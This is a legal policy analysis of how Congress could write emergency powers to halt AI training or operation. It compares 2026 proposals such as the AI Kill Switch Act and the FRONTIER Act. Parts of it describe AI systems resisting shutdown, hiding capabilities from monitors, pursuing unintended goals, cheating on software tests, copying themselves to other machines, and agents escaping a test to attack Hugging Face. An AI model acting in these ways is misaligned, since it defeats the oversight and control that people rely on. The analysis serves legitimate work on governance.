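"Imminent" needs a definition. The Mine Act's definition, reprinted in MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook*, covers conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct them. The pipeline law requires a substantial likelihood that serious harm may occur before a formal proceeding could finish. The pipeline standard is the better model for AI because it limits the emergency power to cases where the ordinary procedure would be too slow.

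The phrase "substantial likelihood" is also worth copying. If Congress required the Secretary to find that harm was probable, the Secretary could not act on a one-in-five chance that a model would disable hospitals across a region. A judge would still decide what "substantial" means, but could take the size of the possible harm into account.

When a danger builds slowly, the parties may dispute whether it is imminent. In February 2023 the government sued a synthetic rubber plant in Louisiana under section 303, arguing that years of exposure to one of its emissions raised the risk of cancer. The company denied that this was an imminent danger. The government dropped the case in March 2025, before the judge had ruled. A halt order based on the chance that a model might someday help somebody build a weapon would lead to the same dispute. Congress should handle such dangers through a slower procedure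 that requires a hearing first.

The Secretary should have to put the findings in writing. A pipeline order must describe the hazard and explain how the restrictions fit it and why the agency's milder powers are not enough. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to try to confirm its information before acting. Requirements like these would have changed the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, in which the Commerce Secretary's letter gave no explanation for the restrictions.

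They also protect the agency. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman* (2003), a federal appeals court considered a different part of the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA issue compliance orders based on "any information available". The court held that punishing a company for disobeying such an order without first proving the underlying violation would deny it due process. A halt statute that let the Secretary act on a rumor and imposed heavy fines would face the same challenge.

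Every required finding gives the company something to contest. But most of these are contests about facts, which favor the agency.

### Milder remedies

Officials who can only close a site or do nothing will sometimes do too much. The Mine Act has several steps below an imminent-danger order. Under *30 USC 814*, an inspector can record a serious violation that does not create an imminent danger. If another violation follows within 90 days and the operator is again at fault, the inspector can order people out of the affected area.

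For a frontier compute facility, the steps might be to cut a model's internet access, pause that model, suspend work in one hall, and finally suspend work across the campus. The Secretary should have to find that the milder steps would not work in time, but should not have to try each one first, because a model copying itself to other machines could finish while officials worked through the list.

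### Time limits and renewals

From 1977, an EPA emergency order under section 303 expired after 24 hours unless the agency sued. In 1990 Congress extended the limit to 60 days.

A time limit needs a renewal clause, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission could suspend trading in a stock "for a period not exceeding ten days". It issued consecutive ten-day orders against the same company for more than a year, until a shareholder challenged them. The justices all agreed that the Commission had exceeded its authority. According to Oyez's case summary, the Commission could not extend a suspension beyond the first ten days without additional circumstances to justify it.

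If the statute allowed a 72-hour halt without providing for renewal, the Secretary might have to let a campus restart while investigators were still looking for the fault. If it allowed unlimited renewals, Order A, the 72-hour stop at one campus, could become a permanent closure. A sensible compromise is to let the Secretary act alone for 72 hours and renew the order once after a hearing, but require a court to approve any further extension. The court requirement comes from the Clean Air Act, and it means that the government has to sue if it wants a long shutdown.

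The time limit on a halt order should start when the Secretary signs the order. Under the pipeline law, the 30 days begin only when the operator petitions for review, so an operator that never petitions gets no automatic end date. The railroad law, *49 USC 20104*, counts its 30 days from the order, but the limit still applies only if the operator has asked for review. Both laws let the Secretary keep the order in force by declaring in writing that the danger persists. A halt statute should not include that exception, because the time limit is meant to restrain the Secretary and the exception would let the Secretary decide whether it applies.

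Congress cannot let one of its houses cancel a halt order, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). But it can make an order expire unless both houses pass an extension and the President signs it.

### Hearings and courts

The Constitution normally requires a hearing before the government deprives anyone of property, except in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop surface mining immediately. The law defined the dangers that justified an order, and an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A 72-hour order would expire before then, so a halt statute should require a hearing within a day or so, by video if necessary.

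Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add that regulators should spell out what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins. They are writing about licensing, but the point also applies to halts, because a company halfway through a lawful training run has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only announced a plan.

An order that stops an entire industry leaves more time for procedure, and section 107(b) of the Mine Act has a suitable one. It covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but might become one, and that existing technology cannot correct. People's worries about the largest training runs fit much the same description. Under section 107(b), the Secretary must investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out of the mine.

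A halt statute should not copy the judicial review provisions of either the Mine Act or the pipeline law. The Mine Act forbids courts to grant temporary relief from an imminent-danger order. The same rule in a halt statute would guarantee the Secretary the full 72 hours, but a company shut down by mistake could not get relief in time. The pipeline law makes an operator finish the agency's own review before going to court, and that review could take longer than Order A lasts.

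The statute should instead let the company go straight to a district court, and it should set a deadline for the court's ruling. It should also say that the Administrative Procedure Act applies, to avoid disputes over an exemption like the one in export control law.

Congress could provide compensation for any order that a court later finds unlawful. This would help the government as well as the company, because a company that could recover its losses of $30 million a day would find it harder to show irreparable harm, and so to get the order paused.

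The railroad law also lets a worker facing imminent injury sue the Secretary for unreasonably failing to issue an emergency order. A hospital under attack by an AI model might want the same right, though Congress would then have to accept lawsuits over failures to order a halt as well as over halts themselves.

### When a clear power is too broad

If Congress wrote only that "the Secretary may order the suspension of any computing", a company challenging an order could not argue that the statute failed to name the power. It would argue instead that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the Secretary.

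This argument rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for giving away legislative power, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). One let the President approve codes of conduct for almost any trade. The other let him ban shipments of oil produced above state limits, and in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* the Court objected that Congress had given no criterion for when to do so. The one-line statute about computing would be uncomfortably close to the oil law.

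The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) set out the current test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that telephone companies must pay into to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap but told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient". By 2025 the charge was nearly 37 percent of the revenue it applied to. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3.

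Under Justice Kagan's majority opinion, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle". The statute must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the limits of its power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. An agency needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole national economy than when it settles a narrow technical point. A statute can give that guidance without numerical limits. Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not have followed instructions by ordering 500 pizzas. A clause limiting a halt to what is "necessary" to end a defined danger should work the same way.

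Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He applied what he called the same test but demanded firmer limits for greater powers. For a domestic tax, that usually means Congress must set the rate or at least cap it. He also wrote that Congress must give far more detailed instructions if it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry, as Order B does.

Gorsuch gave an example of a law with real limits, though he did not say what a halt power would need. A 1922 act set a tariff of four cents a pound on the chemical barium dioxide. The President could change the rate by up to 50 percent, and only to offset a difference in production costs between the United States and its foreign competitors. Gorsuch also accepted that Congress may make a law take effect when the executive finds certain facts. A halt statute can use both approaches by requiring a written finding of danger before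 the power is used and setting numerical limits on its scope and duration.

A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the three main opinions in the case all stress proportion and context, and predicts that lower courts will develop those ideas. A drafter should therefore set stricter terms for a nationwide suspension than for a three-day stop at one campus.

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that the doctrine has even less force in national security. He is also uneasy about broad powers for agencies whose leaders the President cannot remove at will. His unease is a reason to give a halt power to a Cabinet secretary rather than a new independent commission.

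The original hypothetical statute would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. It states a policy of safe operation, and the majority showed that it will read limits into general words when the rest of an act supports them. A vague halt law is more likely to fail because a judge reads it narrowly than because a judge strikes it down.

### Keeping a compute threshold current

A fixed threshold such as 10^27 operations leaves little room for dispute, but it goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, in two years a developer could match today's 10^27-operation model with about an eighth as many operations, well under the threshold.

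A phrase such as "the most dangerous models" would not go out of date, but every developer could deny that its model qualified, and a judge would have to settle each dispute.

Congress faced the same problem in the telephone law and took a middle course. The law describes universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and has the FCC update the definition. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own responsibilities. Kagan disagreed, because the services still had to be essential, affordable and already in wide use. She added that a law guaranteeing everyone a landline would have become obsolete long ago.

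For AI, Congress could set a numerical threshold in the statute, let the Secretary lower it under stated criteria, and set a floor below which the Secretary could not go. The criterion could be the smallest amount of training computation that has produced a model with the dangerous abilities listed in the act. This is an express delegation of the kind courts respect under *Loper Bright*, and the floor would make it resemble the tariff that Gorsuch approved.

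The lower the threshold can fall, the longer Congress can wait before revisiting it. If the eight-month halving continued, a floor of 10^26 would be out of date in a little over two years and a floor of 10^25 in about four and a half. The lower floor would eventually allow the threshold to cover many more models. That does little harm if coverage only lets the Secretary act against a proven danger at one site. It matters much more for a nationwide ban, because each cut in the threshold makes more training illegal.

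Mark and Scher warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. A rule that took eight months to finish would be one halving out of date when it appeared. Congress could let small reductions take effect immediately and have the Secretary take public comments afterward.

Much of the expertise is outside government, and *Consumers' Research* allows the government to use it. In that case, the Court allowed a private company owned by a carriers' association to calculate the figures for the telephone fund because the FCC makes the final decision. So the Secretary could ask outside evaluators which models have dangerous abilities. But Congress should not let a body run by developers set the threshold, since the Court struck down a similar arrangement for coal producers in 1936.

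### Whether any wording is safe

A skeptic could say that careful drafting is pointless, because judges decide which questions are major and how clear a statute must be. The student loan case gives this argument some support, since the Education Secretary lost despite having an express power to "waive or modify" rules.

That law, however, allowed changes to the rules of loan programs and never mentioned canceling debt. The lack of explicit wording also counted against the government in the tariff case, because when Congress delegated tariff powers in other laws, it named duties and limited their size and duration. Gorsuch, who has pressed the doctrine hardest, conceded in *Consumers' Research* that when Congress delegates power clearly and unmistakably, "No canon of construction can bar the way." A judge may still call Order B a major question, but a drafter can supply the clear authorization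 the judge will then look for. The statute would have to name the nationwide ban, because a power to suspend work at "a facility" would not plainly include it.

Two risks remain. The Court could tighten the nondelegation doctrine, as four justices suggested in 2019, although only three dissented when it rejected a nondelegation challenge in 2025. Developers could also argue that a halt restricts speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing system could survive a challenge. A halt statute would be safer if it were triggered by physical harm or disruption rather than by the views a model expresses.

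Clear wording also makes a bill harder to pass, because members of Congress have to vote openly for a power to shut down an industry. Gorsuch regards that as an advantage.

### The invented statute, rewritten

With the limits described above, that one-sentence law could read:

> (a) The Secretary may order the suspension of AI training or operation at a covered facility if the Secretary finds in writing, on stated evidence, that a model or condition there presents a substantial likelihood of death, serious injury or severe disruption of essential services before a hearing could finish, and that milder measures would not suffice.
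>
> (b) The order shall go no further than necessary and end within 72 hours. After a hearing, the Secretary may renew it once, for 14 days. A court may extend it further.
>
> (c) A district court shall rule on any challenge within 48 hours.
>
> (d) A covered facility is one that trains or runs a model trained with over 10^27 operations. The Secretary may by rule lower that number to match the least computation shown to create such dangers, but not below 10^25.
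>
> (e) After a public hearing, the Secretary may suspend all training above that number nationwide for 90 days if the Secretary finds that no available safeguard prevents such dangers. Only Congress may extend this suspension.

Order A would probably stand after a cooling fire if the equipment was still dangerous. The company's best argument would be that the Secretary should have closed one hall instead of the whole campus. If the company sued four hours into the order and won at the 48-hour deadline, it would get back the last 20 hours, worth about $25 million in equipment time.

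The new text would matter most if a model at the campus had attacked a hospital. Under the old statute, the government first had to persuade a judge that "safe operation" included harm outside the building. It would now have to prove that the model was still likely to cause serious harm and that disconnecting it would not be enough. If the developer had already switched the model off and could show that no copies were running, the halt order should fail.

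Order B would fail as the Secretary originally issued it, because it had no end date and no hearing came first. A 90-day version that followed subsection (e) would have a good chance of surviving review. If it idled the equivalent of five 1-gigawatt campuses, it would cost about $13.5 billion, so a court would almost certainly call it a major question. But the statute would explicitly authorize it. The fixed term, the threshold and the required finding should satisfy Kagan's test and might satisfy Gorsuch's.

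The developers would then challenge the finding with testimony from engineers that some safeguard does work, and the Secretary would need a record strong enough to answer them. Even if the ban survived, it would block only about four training runs at the threshold on a 1-gigawatt campus before the 90 days ended. The owner could start the next run on day 91 unless Congress had passed a new law.

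## How current proposals measure up

Members of Congress introduced two bills on July 23, 2026, that would each let a Cabinet secretary order an AI company to stop running a model. The better known is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from answering,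 cut off its users and shut it down.

The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". That phrase does not appear in the bill, so the bill has no definition of it. The Secretary must instead determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of these:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
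- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Events during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing" do not count.

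Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill requires a report to Congress afterwards but no written finding beforehand, and it sets no end date. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

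The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A 1-gigawatt campus costs $30 million a day in equipment time, so a developer facing the idling of a whole campus might find it cheaper to disobey and pay even the larger fine. The bill has no criminal penalties, but the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

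### The words a challenger would attack

The power to order a company to "shut down" a system is explicit, so the major questions doctrine would probably not defeat an order against one company. The company would challenge the definitions instead.

A legal challenge to the bill would first target the revenue test, which depends on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025. The government would answer that "such technology" means all of a company's covered systems taken together, but the definition refers to "a covered technology", in the singular. The bill requires annual rules updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, and this broad, express delegation may allow the Secretary to close the gap.

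The words "goal" and "intention" would be harder to apply, because engineers can observe what a model did but often disagree about what it was pursuing. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario also requires no minimum harm. A coding model that cheats on a customer's software test has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and a company would argue that Congress cannot have meant to authorize a shutdown for that. A judge would probably accept this argument and either read the definition narrowly, in light of its examples about critical infrastructure and tampering with safety restrictions, or find the order disproportionate.

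The words "has occurred" would also prevent the Secretary from acting on strong evidence that a model was about to cause its first disaster. Once an incident has happened, however, the bill does not require the danger to be ongoing for the Secretary to act.

The sponsors say that the bill addresses both the June shutdown of Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it does not clearly cover either. In June, researchers found a way around a model's safeguards, which would count as a listed incident only if the model then did something on the list. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that a test is no longer "controlled" once the agents escape from it, and that the attacker combined the unreleased model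 with one of OpenAI's GPT models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Those arguments are reasonable, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence about escapes from testing.

A fire in a cooling system would not be a covered incident either. The bill therefore could not support Order A, the 72-hour stop at one campus, in the case where the invented statute supported it best. If a model at the campus had attacked a hospital, the Secretary could probably order the company to shut that model down everywhere the company runs it. The bill would not authorize Order B, the nationwide ban on the largest training runs, because an order must go to the company "at issue" after an incident. The listed actions also concern running a model, not training one.

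The bill applies to a model's operator but not to the owner of the building where it runs. A landlord that rents machines to a developer does not sell access to an AI system, so the Secretary could not order it to turn off the power. A cloud company that sells another developer's model through its own service would also be covered if it earned enough from those sales.

As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, and in January he will join the leadership of a House that Democrats control. If the bill does not pass before the session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

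### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, eight days before the Anthropic order. The draft gives no agency the power to halt anything. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents, within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek injunctions, so any halt would require a court order.

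The same two members then turned the draft's frontier AI provisions into the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) and added a halt power. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this covers training, service to customers and the developer's own copies.

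The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

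The bill loosely defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't require the harm itself to be close at hand. The government could argue that a model able to help build a biological weapon presents such a risk today, even if nobody is likely to misuse it for years. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The government has the stronger argument because Congress would have supplied its own definition. A drafter who wanted to limit the power to real emergencies should require the harm to be imminent.

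The definition would also have complicated the June dispute. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic said that every other model it tried could do the same. But a separate provision excludes information that people can find elsewhere only if the other source is not itself a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic would have relied on the first provision and Commerce on the second.

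The procedure has two stages. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary may issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The Secretary cannot issue consecutive provisional orders on the same facts, and must rescind an order once the risk has passed. A developer can request a hearing within 10 days and must get a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing.

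Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may review or pause a provisional one, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer that thinks Commerce has misread the statute would have to wait for the final order. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would ever decide that question. The 18-day Anthropic shutdown would have fit within the provisional period, and 45 days would idle $1.35 billion of equipment time at a 1-gigawatt campus.

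The bill's weakest point is its 30-day wait for a hearing decision. A developer would contrast it with the five days in the surface mining law that the Supreme Court upheld, and argue that the longer wait denies due process. Once an order is final, a federal trial court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or "not in accordance with law". That phrase should be enough for the court to apply its own best reading of the statute.

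A challenger could also cite the bill's definition of a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold. A developer halfway through its first such run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. That argument would probably fail, because it would give the word "development" little effect.

Section 8 orders, unlike the Kill Switch Act, also bind anyone who knows about them and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. A data center operator that kept running a suspended model for its tenant could face penalties, though the Secretary could not simply close the building. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations carry up to 10 years in prison.

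Section 8 would support a version of Order A if a model threatened enough people, but not after a cooling fire. It would not support Order B, because each order must name a developer and a model. It would also bar all federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop Commerce from repeating its June letter on those grounds. An official could still try to avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as the risk that Chinese military intelligence would get the model.

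LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in certain areas of AI safety. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's office published a revised outline on November 19 that would keep the more protective state laws, but no new bill text has followed.

### A stop imposed by Congress itself

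Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and expressly ends the ban. It defines an AI data center as any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", or any site that has high-powered or liquid-cooled racks and draws more than 20 megawatts, one-fiftieth the power of a 1-gigawatt campus.

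This approach largely avoids the major questions and nondelegation doctrines, because Congress, rather than an agency, would decide whether to impose a ban, when, and on whom. The Secretary of Energy would collect reports and inspect sites, and could withhold future permits, but could not start or end the ban.

The bill does not define "upgrading", so a court might still have to decide whether replacing worn-out chips with faster ones is an upgrade or a repair. Another section reintroduces delegation. It would require the Commerce Department to block exports of AI hardware to countries without "comparable" laws, and the department would presumably have to identify those countries.

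The owners' most serious constitutional claim would be that the government had taken their property without compensation. The ban applies to projects already under construction, on which an owner could have spent billions of dollars. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The justices added that a ban of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, and the AI ban has no end date. Owners of half-built sites would have a respectable claim for compensation, but winning it would not necessarily lift the ban.

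Claims based on speech or due process would be weaker, since the ban applies regardless of what a model might produce and courts rarely overturn economic laws for being unwise. Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers data center construction.

Because the moratorium is not a halt order, existing campuses could keep training and serving models on their current machines, no matter how dangerous those models proved to be. According to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

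Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes three other senators' proposals: Kennedy's plan to make developers build in a shutdown mechanism, a Sanders bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and a bipartisan safety bill from Josh Hawley. In September, senators of both parties expected none of them to advance. Kennedy's requirement to install a switch would not by itself give the government power to order anyone to use it.

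### Two designs that answer the June order

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, starts from the lack of any trusted way to check the claim that prompted the June order. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he proposes a new agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If somebody then reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim. It could then issue a temporary mitigation order, but would have to obtain independent validation and publish a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

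The 72-hour period covers the review and does not limit how long a halt can last. A model would normally stay in service while the agency checked the report. That makes sense for a disputed flaw like the one in Fable 5, but not for a model that is copying itself onto other machines. Remedies would become stricter as the danger increased. A narrow flaw might need a patch and monitoring, while a high-risk ability behind weak safeguards would justify restricted access.

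Rasser treats the power to evaluate a model and the power to act on the result as separate problems, and wants Congress to solve both. The case law supports that approach. Rasser also wants to protect the agency's leaders with fixed terms, which is riskier. A fixed term gives little protection if the President can fire the leader at will, and Justice Kavanaugh is uneasy about giving broad powers to officials whom the President cannot remove.

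The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, puts more weight on the company's rights. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado calls for defined capability thresholds, written notice, a chance to respond and repair the fault, fixed timelines and an appeal. Maldonado models this on how software companies already handle security flaws. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, the company gets time to fix it, and regulators escalate only if the fix fails. Maldonado would allow a faster response to a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

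The most demanding part of this design is a rule of evidence that would require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that open-weight models (which anyone can download) and foreign ones do not already have the same ability. That would have put Anthropic's main factual argument at the center of the June dispute. The rule could also hinder the government's response to an attack, since stopping the machines doing the damage is useful even if other models could do the same.

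Maldonado also wants Congress to codify the June 2 executive order on AI. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and if Congress copied that disclaimer into the same statute as a new shutdown power, a company could cite it to argue for a narrower reading of that power.

### Objections to a shutdown power

The main commercial objection is that customers will not rely on a product that Washington can switch off. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was shut down, and argues that such shutdowns push buyers toward Chinese open-weight models, which no US authority can recall. Rasser shares the concern but replies that businesses can plan for a scheduled review, unlike a sudden letter. Officials used export law when they had no better statute, so refusing to pass one would not give customers the certainty they want.

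The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the hospitals' problem. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules on shutdown capability, but the Act does not repeat that requirement for the emergency power. A company would have to argue that an order that shut down hospital systems was not "proportionate".

Critics also expect any such agency to fall under the influence of the industry or the President. Rasser answers that the June order already showed such influence, because it followed a private report from Amazon's chief executive to a Cabinet secretary and produced no public record. The comparison is fair, though it supports published findings and court review more than any particular agency. Staffing is a harder problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser wants as the new agency's technical core, has about 30 employees and has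 received about $30 million since 2024.

Civil-liberties critics argue that a power to close a service through which millions of people read and write is a power over speech. In 2010, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a similar objection to a Senate cybersecurity bill that opponents called an "internet kill switch", warning that it could threaten free speech and privacy. The sponsors' 2011 version expressly denied the government any power to shut down the internet.

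These critics can object to a specific clause in the Kill Switch Act. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend a particular user whom the Secretary considers likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. The bill gives only the company a right of appeal, so the suspended user would have to find another way into court. Supporters can fairly answer that most of the bill's triggers concern what a system does rather than the opinions it expresses, but that does not justify the clause on individual users. Congress could delete that clause without weakening the power to stop a dangerous model.

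### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Named act | Object | Trigger | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stop a system's answers, cut off users, or "shut down" | Systems built with over $100 million of computing, at companies earning $500 million from them | A "covered incident" has occurred | None | Reconsideration within five days; appeals court in Washington |
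| Great American AI Act draft | None for an agency; courts can issue injunctions | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | A violation of the act | Set by the court | The government must go to court first |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing decision within 30 days; almost no court review until a final order |
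| Data center moratorium | Congress bans construction and upgrading | AI data centers | The law takes effect | Until Congress ends it | Constitutional claims, and disputes over what the ban covers |
| Rasser | Temporary mitigation order | Frontier models | Acute threat, after a 72-hour review | Lapses without a written determination in 30 days | Court review |
| Maldonado | Graduated remedies, up to a shutdown | Mainly hosted models whose weights are not public | Capability thresholds, not yet specified | Fixed timelines, not yet specified | An appeal, forum not specified |
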